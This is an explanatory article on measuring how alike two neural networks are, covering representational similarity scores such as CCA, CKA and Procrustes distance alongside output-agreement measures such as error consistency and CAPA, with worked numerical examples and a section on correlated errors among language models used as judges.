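# Representational similarity and functional agreement between neural networks

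## What it means for two networks to be the same

A neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through a series of layers to produce an output, such as a label. Training adjusts the numerical weights in those layers, which start from random values. Two networks with the same design and training data, but different random seeds for their starting weights, end up with different weights and usually perform about equally well. Researchers compare such networks in two ways. Representational similarity measures how alike their internal activity is, and functional agreement measures how closely their outputs match on the same inputs. It would be convenient if one measurement could stand in for the other. Someone who has worked out how one network detects faces would like to know whether the finding holds for the other network without repeating the work.

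In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four closely followed the design of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks ranked the correct label first on between 58.65% and 58.84% of held-out photographs.

Accuracy measures how many images a network gets right, regardless of which ones, so these four networks need not be copies of one another. The lowest and highest of their accuracies are compatible with a disagreement rate (the share of images on which the two networks predict different labels) of just 0.2%, but also with both networks being right on only 17.5% of the images and disagreeing on all the rest. Finding the actual rate for a pair requires comparing their predictions image by image, and even that doesn't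 show what happens inside the networks.

### Layers, activations and the trouble with neurons

Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number, its activation, for each input. To compare layers, researchers run the network on a fixed set of inputs and record the activations of the layer of interest in a table. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey, defines the representation of a layer as this matrix, with $N$ rows for the inputs and $D$ columns for the neurons. One of the late layers in AlexNet has 4,096 neurons, so a thousand photographs give a 1,000 by 4,096 matrix. Each row contains the whole layer's activations for one photograph, and each column contains one neuron's activations for all the photographs.

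The matrix depends on the chosen inputs as much as on the network. In *SVCCA*, Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017) considered using a lookup table of a neuron's response to every possible input instead. They rejected this because such a table would be impossible to build, and because they wanted to know how a neuron responds to a particular kind of data, such as natural images, rather than to noise.

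When two networks receive the same inputs, the rows of their matrices line up, so row 17 is photograph 17 in both. But column 17 is neuron 17 in each network, and those two neurons have no particular relation, because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary. To see why, suppose a layer has two neurons, and the next layer multiplies their activations by two weights and adds the results.

| | Activations, image 1 | Activations, image 2 | Next layer's weights | Result for images 1 and 2 |
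|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original layer | 5, 0 | 0, 5 | 1, −1 | 5, −5 |
| Neurons swapped | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | −1, 1 | 5, −5 |
| Layer rotated | 3, 4 | −4, 3 | 1.4, 0.2 | 5, −5 |

Swapping the two neurons doesn't change the next layer's output as long as their weights are swapped too. Rotating the layer makes both neurons respond to both images, whereas each originally responded to only one. Neither rotated neuron has a counterpart in the original layer, but the next layer still computes the same result if its weights are adjusted to match. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) gives the general rule. If $X$ is the representation and $W$ is the next layer's weights, multiplying $X$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $W$ by its inverse leaves the product unchanged, since $(XA)(A^{-1}W) = XW$.

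Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, connected the early layers of one ImageNet classifier directly to the late layers of another with a similar design. The joined network misclassified more than 99% of images. When they put a small trained linear map at the join, after the first layer, the error fell to 43%, the same as the intact network's.

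Most methods in this field differ in how they treat the columns. The wider question is much older than neural networks. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, 2023) traces it to Locke, who wondered whether one could ever tell that two people see colours differently, and neuroscientists were comparing brains with related tools by 2008. Work on modern deep networks began in earnest around 2015. Li and colleagues tried reordering one network's neurons to match another's. In the first layer, the best-matched neurons correlated almost perfectly and the worst-matched at only about 0.3, so only some features recur across seeds. Lenc and Vedaldi's trained join, now known as model stitching, appeared at a conference the same year. In 2017 Raghu and colleagues compared the spaces that whole layers span instead of single neurons, using canonical correlation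 analysis (CCA), which finds the best-correlated pairs of directions in two representations. Two of their small networks were nearly identical by this comparison, although their individual neurons looked quite different. Kornblith and colleagues responded in 2019 with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how each network arranges the inputs relative to one another. CKA matched corresponding layers across seeds where the CCA-based scores failed. By then the scores plainly contradicted each other. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) proposed judging them by whether they track differences in behaviour, and benchmarks such as *ReSi* (2024) have continued in that direction.

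The dispute over CCA and CKA was partly about which changes to a layer a similarity score should ignore. Raghu and colleagues wanted a score that ignores every invertible linear change, because the next layer can undo it. Kornblith and colleagues wanted to ignore only rotations and uniform rescaling. They pointed out that training is sensitive to stretching some directions more than others. Such stretching also distorts the distances between inputs, which rotation preserves and which tend to be similar in independently trained networks. Every similarity score therefore includes a judgement about what "the same" means.

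### Four kinds of sameness

At least four different claims can hide behind the statement that two networks are the same.

| Kind of sameness | What it means | What would show that it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Same outputs | On a stated set of inputs, the two networks give the same outputs. | Run both on those inputs and count the disagreements. |
| Same information | Whatever a given kind of classifier can learn about a stated property from one layer, it can learn from the other. | A classifier that receives both layers does no better than one that receives either layer alone. |
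| Interchangeable layers | The early layers of either network can feed the late layers of the other through a simple map. | Each joined network performs as well as the intact network that supplied its late layers. |
| Same procedure | Both networks reach their outputs through the same intermediate steps. | Altering a step in one network and its counterpart in the other changes both outputs in the same way. |

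Sameness of outputs is the easiest kind to check but also the easiest to overstate, because it is established only for the inputs tested. Klabunde and colleagues warn that two networks may agree closely just because the inputs are easy, and that out-of-distribution inputs (inputs from a different source than the training data) tend to reveal differences.

The precise version of "same information" comes from Almudévar and Ortega (2026), in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*. Write $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ for the two representations and $Y$ for the property of interest, for instance the correct label. The layers hold the same information about $Y$ when

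$$I(Z_2; Y \mid Z_1) = I(Z_1; Y \mid Z_2) = 0,$$

which says that once one layer is known, the other adds nothing about $Y$. This asks for more than equal accuracy. Suppose a classifier fitted to either layer gets 80% of images right, but the two classifiers fail on different images. A third classifier with access to both layers could then do better than 80%, so each layer must hold something that the other lacks.

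In practice the definition requires two further choices. The first is the kind of classifier used to read the representation. A layer may encode the label in a way that a large network could extract but a linear classifier could not, so Almudévar and Ortega define information relative to a family of predictors. The second choice is $Y$. Almudévar and Ortega trained image classifiers on 100 fine categories and tested the same representations on both those categories and 20 broader ones. Pairs of layers were at least as similar on the broad categories as on the fine ones, with rare exceptions that they attributed to noise in the fitting. This is expected, since two layers that have discarded different details about breeds of flower may both still encode that the picture shows a flower.

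Interchangeability depends on what kind of map connects two layers, not just on whether one exists. Lenc and Vedaldi observe that if a layer loses no information about its input, some map from it to any other layer always exists, so they look for a simple one. Direction also matters. A layer's input can always be mapped to its output, because the layer itself is that map, but the reverse may be impossible if the layer has discarded information. Almudévar and Ortega conclude that a successful join in one direction establishes only half of the claim that two representations are interchangeable.

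Sameness of procedure is the most demanding of the four, and similarity scores provide the least evidence for it. Consider two programs that decide whether a positive whole number is divisible by nine. One divides by nine and checks the remainder. The other adds up the digits, repeating until a single digit is left, and checks whether that digit is nine. They give the same answer for every number but use different procedures. A score that compares activations at one layer covers only one stage of the computation, not how the network got there or what it does next. Sucholutsky and colleagues list the relationship between representation and computation among the field's open problems.

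### The readout a network has and the readout one could fit

A readout turns a representation into an output. A network's own readout is the layers that come after the one under study. A researcher can also replace those layers with a new readout fitted to the activations, usually a linear classifier. A classifier fitted to test whether a representation encodes some property is called a probe.

Two networks can have identical hidden layers and still give different outputs. If we copy a classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs, then swap the two labels at the output of the copy, the networks will disagree on every photograph. Their hidden layers are still identical, so any sensible similarity score will be perfect, and a readout fitted to one will do exactly as well when fitted to the other. This example is artificial, but a milder version arises whenever two networks have similar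 activations and weigh them differently in the last step. Klabunde and colleagues allow for this case when they write that if two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference.

A fitted readout can also succeed where the network has no corresponding output. Ding and colleagues worked with versions of BERT, a language model, that had learned to predict missing words but had never been trained to classify anything. A linear probe on the last layer could still tell positive from negative film reviews 80% of the time. This shows that the information was available in that layer, but not whether BERT uses it to fill in missing words.

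Much confusion comes from authors using "functional similarity" in two senses. Klabunde and colleagues mean a comparison of the networks' actual outputs. Almudévar and Ortega mean that the two layers hold the same information about the task. They say explicitly that the predictions of the existing readouts need not match, though they would if both readouts were perfect. One of their main results is that representational similarity is sufficient but not necessary for functional similarity. This result doesn't guarantee that networks with matching activations make matching predictions, although a reader who takes "functional" in the ordinary sense will conclude that it does. The cat-and-dog pair meets their definition in full, but its predictions never match.

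Ding and colleagues use both kinds of readout, comparing similarity scores with the accuracy of fitted probes in some tests and with the accuracy of whole models on out-of-distribution inputs in others. *ReSi* uses the models' own outputs, and in one test correlates similarity scores with differences in accuracy. This avoids fitting a readout but brings back the difficulty with the four AlexNets, since two networks of equal accuracy can disagree on individual images. Stitching falls between the two kinds because it uses the network's own late layers but fits the map that feeds them.

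### Two ways for a score to mislead

A similarity score can be high for two networks that behave differently, or low for two networks that behave alike. Ding and colleagues use terms from statistical testing to describe scores that avoid these errors. A score avoids the first error if it has sensitivity, meaning that it responds to changes that affect behaviour, and the second if it has specificity, meaning that it is unaffected by changes that don't.

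Two popular similarity scores, CKA and PWCCA (a variant of CCA), fail in opposite directions. One test of sensitivity deleted principal components (the directions along which the activations vary) from the last layer of BERT, starting with those that vary least. A deletion counted as detected once the score put the damaged layer further from the original than the last layer of a second BERT trained from another seed. CKA did not detect the damage until 97% of the components were gone. By then the accuracy of the sentiment probe had dropped from 80% to 63%, on a task where guessing gives 50%. PWCCA responded more to a change of seed than to a change of layer. It placed the seventh layer of one BERT further from the seventh layer of a BERT trained from another seed than from any other layer of its own network.

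The second result is an error only if the two siblings behave alike, which depends on the inputs. Ding and colleagues also examined 100 copies of BERT that other researchers had fine-tuned from the same starting model, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies performed about equally well on ordinary test sentences, but their accuracy ranged from 0 to nearly 60% on a set built to catch classifiers that rely on words the two sentences share. Someone who had only the ordinary test results would think a score that separates these networks was oversensitive. PWCCA, the score that had failed the seed test, tracked the differences in accuracy on the second set better than CKA did.

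## How to measure agreement between outputs

Outputs are easier to compare than hidden layers. The order of neurons in a hidden layer is arbitrary, but if two classifiers use the same list of labels, the third output stands for the same label in both. A classifier usually gives a probability for every label. Klabunde and colleagues call these probabilities soft predictions, and the label with the highest probability the hard prediction. The disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two classifiers predict different labels, uses only hard predictions. Papers about retraining often call it churn. Computing it doesn't require labelled inputs.

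### How far accuracy limits disagreement

If two classifiers have accuracies $p$ and $q$, their disagreement rate $d$ must satisfy

$$|p-q| \;\le\; d \;\le\; \min(1,\; 2-p-q).$$

The lower limit holds because the more accurate classifier must be right, and the other wrong, on at least a fraction $|p-q|$ of the inputs. The upper limit holds because two classifiers can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. If each is 90% accurate, their errors together cover at most 20% of the inputs, so they disagree on at most 20%. If they miss the same inputs and give the same wrong labels, they never disagree.

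Two classifiers that are each 90% accurate may disagree on 0 to 20% of inputs. The range is 0 to 80% if both are 60% accurate, and 0 to 2% if both are 99% accurate. If one is 99% accurate and the other 60%, the disagreement rate must lie between 39% and 41%. Accuracy therefore narrowly limits the disagreement rate only when at least one classifier is nearly perfect.

### Correcting for chance agreement

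Disagreement rates are hard to compare across pairs of classifiers because they tend to fall as accuracy rises. If two classifiers are each 60% accurate and make errors independently, exactly one of them is right on 48% of inputs. If both are 90% accurate, this falls to 18%, even though their errors are still independent.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced error consistency to remove this effect. They count the share of inputs on which both classifiers are right or both are wrong, $c_{\text{obs}}$, and compare it with the share that independent errors would produce:

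$$c_{\text{exp}} = pq + (1-p)(1-q), \qquad \kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

The second formula is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare human raters. It is 0 when the overlap is what chance would produce and 1 when the classifiers are right and wrong on exactly the same inputs.

Suppose two classifiers are each 90% accurate, and they are either both right or both wrong on 90% of inputs. Chance agreement is $0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$. The pair exceeds chance by 0.08 out of a possible 0.18, so kappa is 0.44. On the remaining 10% of inputs, exactly one classifier is right, so their labels differ. Each classifier is right alone on 5% of inputs, which leaves 85% where both are right and 5% where both are wrong. When both are wrong, they might give the same label or different ones. The disagreement rate can therefore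 be anywhere from 10% to 15% with the same kappa.

Kappa also depends partly on accuracy. Two classifiers with 90% accuracy that never misclassify the same input have a kappa of only −0.11. If the accuracies are 95% and 85%, kappa can't exceed 0.46, even if the worse classifier makes every error the better one does. High accuracy also leaves few errors to compare. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) recommends at least 1,000 inputs per classifier, with accuracy around 75% and no higher than 90%. It also reexamines influential comparisons between networks and brains and finds many of them statistically unreliable.

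Geirhos and colleagues compared sixteen ImageNet classifiers with people on silhouettes, line drawings and photographs with the texture of a different object. The networks were more consistent with one another than people were with one another, although people were more accurate (75% against 54% on silhouettes). Consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and texture images, so Geirhos and colleagues conclude that networks and people probably use very different strategies. They don't infer a shared strategy from high consistency, because they consider similar errors necessary but not sufficient for one.

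### Confidence and the choice of wrong answer

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) object in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that error consistency counts two different wrong answers as agreement and ignores how confident each model is. They illustrate the second problem with a two-option question. If one model gives the options probabilities of 0.49 and 0.51 and another gives them 0.51 and 0.49, their hard predictions differ although their outputs are almost the same. If one model gives 0.99 and 0.01 and the other gives 0.51 and 0.49, their hard predictions match although their confidence differs greatly.

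Jensen-Shannon divergence separates these cases. For two sets of output probabilities $P$ and $Q$ on one input, let $M$ be their average. Then

$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i P_i \log_2 \frac{P_i}{M_i} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i Q_i \log_2 \frac{Q_i}{M_i},$$

which is 0 for identical probabilities and 1 when the models put all their probability on different labels. The first pair above has a divergence of about 0.0003 and the second about 0.27. To compare two networks, one averages this over the inputs. The average may be substantial even if the labels never differ, for instance because one network is more confident throughout, so it can't replace the disagreement rate. It also makes no correction for accuracy.

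Goel and colleagues propose a measure that includes such a correction, which they call chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA). Imagine that each model answers a multiple-choice question by drawing an option at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the probability that both draw the same option, averaged over the questions:

$$c^{\,p}_{\text{obs}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sum_{o} p_1(o \mid x)\, p_2(o \mid x).$$

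For chance agreement, let $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ be the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option, and suppose each model spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If every question has $k$ options, this gives

$$c^{\,p}_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1 \bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1}.$$

The last step is the same as for kappa. In the 90% example, suppose there are four options and both models are always certain of their answers. CAPA is 0.46 if the models choose the same option whenever both are wrong, and 0.20 if they never do. Error consistency is 0.44 in both cases.

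CAPA can be low even for identical models. Suppose that on every question, two copies of a model assign probability 0.7 to the correct option and 0.1 to each of three wrong ones. Observed agreement is $0.49 + 0.03 = 0.52$ and chance agreement is also 0.52, so CAPA is zero. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is also zero, but a divergence of zero means that the outputs are identical. CAPA alone is therefore not enough to tell whether compressing or retraining a model has changed its outputs.

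| Measure | What it requires | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement rate | Hard predictions | Confidence, and how much agreement accuracy alone produces |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | Probabilities | Whether a difference changes the label, and how much agreement accuracy alone produces |
| Error consistency | Hard predictions and correct answers | Confidence, and which wrong answer each model gives |
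| CAPA | Probabilities and correct answers | Whether some wrong options are more tempting than others, and whether two uncertain models are uncertain in the same way |

### The same networks on different inputs

All four measures compare two networks on a particular set of inputs, and the result can be very different on another set. The clearest example is the 100 fine-tuned copies of BERT mentioned earlier. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained them on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which the first sentence may imply the second, contradict it or do neither. The copies differed only in the starting weights of the final classifier and the order of the training examples.

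The 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on held-out MNLI examples. Two copies with accuracies near 84% could disagree on up to 32% of examples, but pairs disagreed on only 6.9% on average. This implies an error consistency of at least 0.74 for a typical pair. All the copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on another 526.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the copies on HANS, a dataset for detecting models that rely on shortcuts. One shortcut is to assume that a sentence implies any other sentence built from the same words. A model using it would predict that "the doctor visited the lawyer" implies "the lawyer visited the doctor". On the examples where this shortcut fails, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% (Ding and colleagues give 0 to nearly 60%). On the subset that swaps subject and object, as in the doctor example, it ranged from 0 to 66%, so the worst and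 best copies must have disagreed on about two thirds of that subset.

These networks were nearly interchangeable on ordinary sentences but differed greatly on a simple point of grammar. The ordinary test set didn't reveal this because the shortcut usually gives the right answer there. More examples of the same kind would have made the 6.9% estimate more precise but still wouldn't have revealed the difference.

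### Shared mistakes among current language models

Companies often use one language model to check another that was trained separately, which helps less if both make the same mistakes. Agreement on correct answers isn't very informative because, as *A Statistical Framework for Auditing Behavioral Dependence and Induced Bias* (2026) points out, most tasks have a single correct solution, so good models converge on it. Researchers therefore concentrate on errors.

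Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models choose the same option when both are wrong. Among 349 models on one public leaderboard, the average was 42%, compared with 12.7% expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Among 71 models on another, it was 60%, compared with 33%. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five bands by accuracy and used CAPA to compare each model with those in its band from other developers. They also found that more accurate models made more similar mistakes.

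*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges picking the better of two responses. On 400 pairs, the three averaged 92% accuracy, and the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Five small open-weight judges averaged 66%, with a correlation of 0.20. These averages imply that when one strong judge is wrong, each of the others is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with 8% if their errors were independent. For the small judges, the figures are about 47% and 34%. The strong judges disagree far less often than the small ones, and they share a larger proportion of their errors.

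Whether this means the models are becoming more alike depends on how often we think independent models would agree. Jo (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, argues that any claim of excess agreement depends on this baseline and on the models and questions included. Suppose half the questions are so easy that two models always get them right, and on the other half each is right half the time, independently. Both models are 75% accurate, and their error consistency is 0.33 solely because the questions differ in difficulty. But difficulty probably doesn't explain the result for the strong judges. Hossain and colleagues adjusted for it, using the small judges' errors to measure how hard each pair was, and the average correlation among six frontier judges barely changed.

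Some questions also have a tempting wrong answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, correct for such options by using the other 36 models to estimate, for each pair among 38, how often wrong answers to the same question coincide. Some excess agreement remained after this correction. On their scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, it averaged about 0.17 for the pairs whose free-form writing had the most similar sequential patterns and 0.09 for the least similar pairs.

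A third possibility is that the answer key is wrong. McCoy and colleagues thought that some of the 526 examples that all their copies missed were mislabelled. This matters more as models improve, because mislabelled questions make up a growing share of the apparent errors. If two judges were truly right 96% of the time, with independent errors, on a two-option test where 4% of the answers in the key were wrong, both would appear to be about 92% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of about 0.46. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of wrong labels and found it small, but they used open-weight judges, which make many more errors of their own.

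*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) provides some contrary evidence. It scored how far models deviated from the desired response on 62 tasks. The scores of the two best models, a Claude and a Gemini, were nearly uncorrelated (0.12), while the weaker models' scores had an average correlation of 0.90 with one another. The study used few tasks and measured deviation rather than agreement on answers, so it doesn't outweigh the larger studies. On questions with fixed options, the evidence still suggests that better models share more of their errors. It is unclear how much of this overlap comes from the models and how much from the questions and answer keys.

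Pairwise figures are not enough to compare three or more models. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that groups with the same accuracies and pairwise correlations can differ in how often all their members fail together. For example, if three classifiers are each wrong on half the inputs and the errors of every pair are independent, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the inputs or on none.

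### A procedure for comparing two networks

1. **Fix the inputs.** Choose them before looking at any results, and include at least one set on which a shortcut and the intended rule give different answers, as HANS does. For language models, fix the prompt and the answer format as well. Chen put the same graduate-level science questions to models without the answer options, and the measured rate at which all of them failed together changed.

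2. **Measure how much retrained copies disagree.** Train several copies of one of the networks with different seeds and compute the disagreement rate for each pair on the chosen inputs. If another network disagrees with a BERT copy on 8% of MNLI examples, that means little when two copies already disagree on 6.9%. The baseline has to come from the same inputs. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) reports that on one dataset, changing the split between training and test examples moved the disagreement rate by up to 5.6 percentage points. It also depends on the training method. In *Exponential Moving Average of Weights in Deep Learning* (2024), networks that used a running average of their weights disagreed less across seeds than ordinarily trained ones.

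Outsiders can't retrain a commercial language model. They can ask it the same question several times, but this captures only the randomness from sampling, not from training. Where retraining is feasible, the baseline agreement between retrained copies can be surprisingly low. Hossain and colleagues fine-tuned a small judge with different seeds and found error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39 between the copies, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

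3. **Count the outcomes.** If the correct labels are available, record the share of inputs on which both networks are right, only the first is right, only the second is right, both give the same wrong answer, and both give different wrong answers. The disagreement rate and error consistency follow directly from these five numbers. They also show whether the networks disagree mainly on inputs that at least one of them gets right. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that retrained image classifiers disagreed more on misclassified images, but also on some that they had classified correctly.

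4. **Report labels and probabilities together.** Give the disagreement rate and the average Jensen-Shannon divergence side by side, for the two networks and for the retrained copies. Add error consistency or CAPA when comparing pairs with different accuracies, and state what chance baseline it assumes. Resample the inputs to obtain a confidence interval for each figure. On the 400 pairs that Hossain and colleagues used, the interval around the strong judges' correlation of 0.56 ran from 0.42 to 0.68.

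## How to compute a representational similarity score

A representational similarity score compares the representations $X$ and $Y$ of the same $n$ inputs in two layers, which may have different numbers of neurons. To compute it, one matches the rows of the two matrices by input, centers the columns, puts both matrices on a common scale and compares them. Published scores differ mainly in the comparison step, but the earlier steps can change the result just as much.

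### Preparing the matrices

Matching rows must come from the same input in exactly the same form. Data-loading code that shuffles images or crops them at random breaks this match without raising an error, and the resulting low score looks like a real difference between the networks.

Centering means subtracting each column's average from that column, so that every neuron has mean zero over the inputs. Suppose two layers have one neuron each, with activations 25, 25, 15, 15 and 25, 15, 25, 15 on four inputs. The neurons are uncorrelated, and their linear CKA is 0 after centering. Without centering it is 0.89, because both neurons have a large average, which raises the score. Such averages are common because many networks use neurons whose activations can't go below zero.

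Papers lay out the matrices differently, so it is easy to center along the wrong axis. Ding and colleagues say they put neurons in rows, and their CKA formula fits that layout. But their instruction to center each column and their Procrustes formula both fit the layout with inputs in rows. Anyone copying formulas between papers should check the layout first.

Dividing the whole matrix by its Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, removes overall scale. This step affects Procrustes distance but not CCA or CKA, whose formulas already cancel scale. Dividing each neuron's activations by their standard deviation instead makes weak neurons as large as strong ones, which can change a score drastically.

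### Three small layers

The following layers have three neurons each, and their columns already have mean zero.

| Input | Label | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 5, 0.5, 0.5 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 2 | dog | 5, −0.5, −0.5 | 5, 0, 0 | 0, −0.5, −0.5 |
| 3 | cat | −5, 0.5, −0.5 | −5, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, −0.5 |
| 4 | dog | −5, −0.5, 0.5 | −5, 0, 0 | 0, −0.5, 0.5 |

Each layer uses some of the same three directions. The singular values, whose squares are proportional to the variance along each direction, are (10, 1, 1) for A, (10, 0, 0) for B and (0, 1, 1) for C. Only the second direction carries the label, so a linear readout can separate cats from dogs perfectly in A and C. In B, inputs 1 and 2 have identical activations but different labels, and so do inputs 3 and 4, so every readout is right on exactly half the inputs.

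For someone who cares about cats and dogs, A resembles C and differs from B. Most of the scores below give the opposite answer.

### CCA, SVCCA and PWCCA

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the neurons in one layer and a weighted sum of those in the other that correlate as strongly as possible over the inputs. Their correlation is $\rho_1$. It then looks for the next best pair, with the restriction that each new sum must be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from its layer, and continues until it has $p$ correlations, where $p$ is the number of neurons in the narrower layer. Mean CCA is their average:

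$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i.$$

In practice, one finds matrices $Q_X$ and $Q_Y$ whose orthonormal columns span the same spaces as the columns of $X$ and $Y$. The correlations are the singular values of $Q_X^\top Q_Y$. Some papers average the squared correlations instead.

Layers A and B share one direction exactly and B has no others, so the correlations are 1, 0 and 0. Dividing their sum by three gives a mean CCA of 1/3. Software that divides by the number of directions B uses would return 1, so a report should state the divisor.

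SVCCA removes each layer's weakest directions before applying CCA, because Raghu and colleagues argued that they are mostly noise. It keeps the principal components that together explain a set share of the variance, usually 99%. SVCCA therefore keeps two directions in layer A, where the first explains 98.04% of the variance, and one in layer B. Dividing by the smaller number of kept directions, as Kornblith and colleagues do, gives a score of exactly 1, even though layer B has lost the label.

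PWCCA keeps all the directions but replaces the plain average with a weighted one:

$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i\alpha_i}, \qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|.$$

Here $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found in $X$, scaled to length one, and $x_j$ is the $j$-th column of $X$. A direction gets a large weight if many neurons in $X$ follow it strongly. For A and B, the weights from layer A are 10, 1 and 1, and PWCCA is 10/12, or 0.83. With weights from layer B it is 1. The score is therefore asymmetric, and one has to say which layer supplied the weights. (The second and third correlations are both zero, so CCA can choose any two perpendicular directions in that plane. Depending on its choice, software may return a value as low as 0.78.)

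### Linear CKA

CKA avoids matching directions and compares how each layer arranges the inputs. The Gram matrix $XX^\top$ contains the inner product between the activations for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA treats the two Gram matrices as long lists of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between them. Because

$$\langle XX^\top, YY^\top\rangle = \|Y^\top X\|_F^2,$$

the same number can be computed from the neurons:

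$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}.$$

The second form saves a lot of memory when there are many more inputs than neurons. Kornblith and colleagues compared translation models on 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words), so one Gram matrix would have 5.7 billion entries.

The Gram matrix of layer A contains only the values 25.5, 24.5 and −25. In layer B, the corresponding values are 25, 25 and −25. The cosine between the two is

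$$\frac{100^2}{\sqrt{100^2+1+1}\times 100} = 0.9999.$$

The only difference between a layer that encodes the label and one that doesn't is a change of 0.5 in numbers around 25. If we first divided each neuron's activations by their standard deviation, CKA would fall to 0.58.

Other versions replace the inner product with a different measure of similarity. Kornblith and colleagues also tried a Gaussian function of the distance between inputs, which gives nearby pairs more influence, and found similar results in most experiments. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists further variants, including one for small samples and one that compares inputs within a class. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (Cloos, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports at least 12 variations of CKA, so knowing only that a study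 used CKA is not enough to reproduce its result.

### Procrustes distance

Procrustes distance measures how far apart two layers remain after the best rotation (or reflection) of one onto the other. If $Q$ is that rotation,

$$d^2 = \min_{Q^\top Q=I}\|XQ-Y\|_F^2 = \|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\|X^\top Y\|_*,$$

where the nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of the singular values. One doesn't need to search for the rotation, since the singular value decomposition of $X^\top Y$ gives the answer directly. After centering and division by the Frobenius norm, $d^2$ lies between 0 and 2. For A and B it is

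$$2 - 2\times\frac{10\times 10}{\sqrt{102}\times 10} = 0.02.$$

If one layer has fewer neurons than the other, adding columns of zeros to its activation matrix makes the widths match without changing the distances between inputs. Another option is to reduce both layers to the same small number of principal components, but this discards anything carried by the weaker components before the comparison. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026), a critique of similarity analysis in neuroscience, uses the top 15 components.

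Procrustes results also come in several forms, which can make the same pair of layers look more or less alike. Cloos and colleagues use an angular score, $1-\tfrac{2}{\pi}\arccos(1-d^2/2)$, which is 0.91 for A and B. The cosine in that formula, $1-d^2/2$, is also a published score, called normalised Bures similarity, and equals 0.99 for A and B. Cloos and colleagues found no threshold that marks a good score on every dataset. In recordings from monkeys' brains, an angular Procrustes score of 0.5 might be good for one dataset, while another required 0.8.

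### Nearest-neighbour overlap

The last score uses only which inputs are close together. For each input $i$, let $N_X(i)$ be the set of its $k$ nearest neighbours in the first layer and $N_Y(i)$ the set in the second. The mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_X(i)\cap N_Y(i)|}{k}.$$

A variant, the Jaccard similarity, divides the number of shared neighbours by the number of distinct inputs across the two sets. With $k=1$, the overlap between layers A and B is 1, because in both layers the nearest neighbour of input 1 is input 2 and the nearest neighbour of input 3 is input 4. Each pair consists of a cat and a dog.

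The comparison tests fine detail when $k$ is small and broad groupings when $k$ is large, but at $k=n-1$ the overlap is always 1. *RL's Razor* (2025), a paper on forgetting in fine-tuned models, defines a hybrid measure called CKNNA as CKA restricted to pairs of inputs that are among each other's nearest neighbours in both layers.

### Why the scores disagree

The table gives all the results for the three layers.

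| | A compared with B | A compared with C |
|---|---|---|
| Can the second layer's readout find the label? | No (50%) | Yes (100%) |
| Mean CCA | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| SVCCA | 1 | 0.50 |
| PWCCA, weights from A | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 | 0.01 |
| Squared Procrustes distance (0 to 2) | 0.02 | 1.72 |
| Neighbour overlap, $k=1$ | 1 | 0 |

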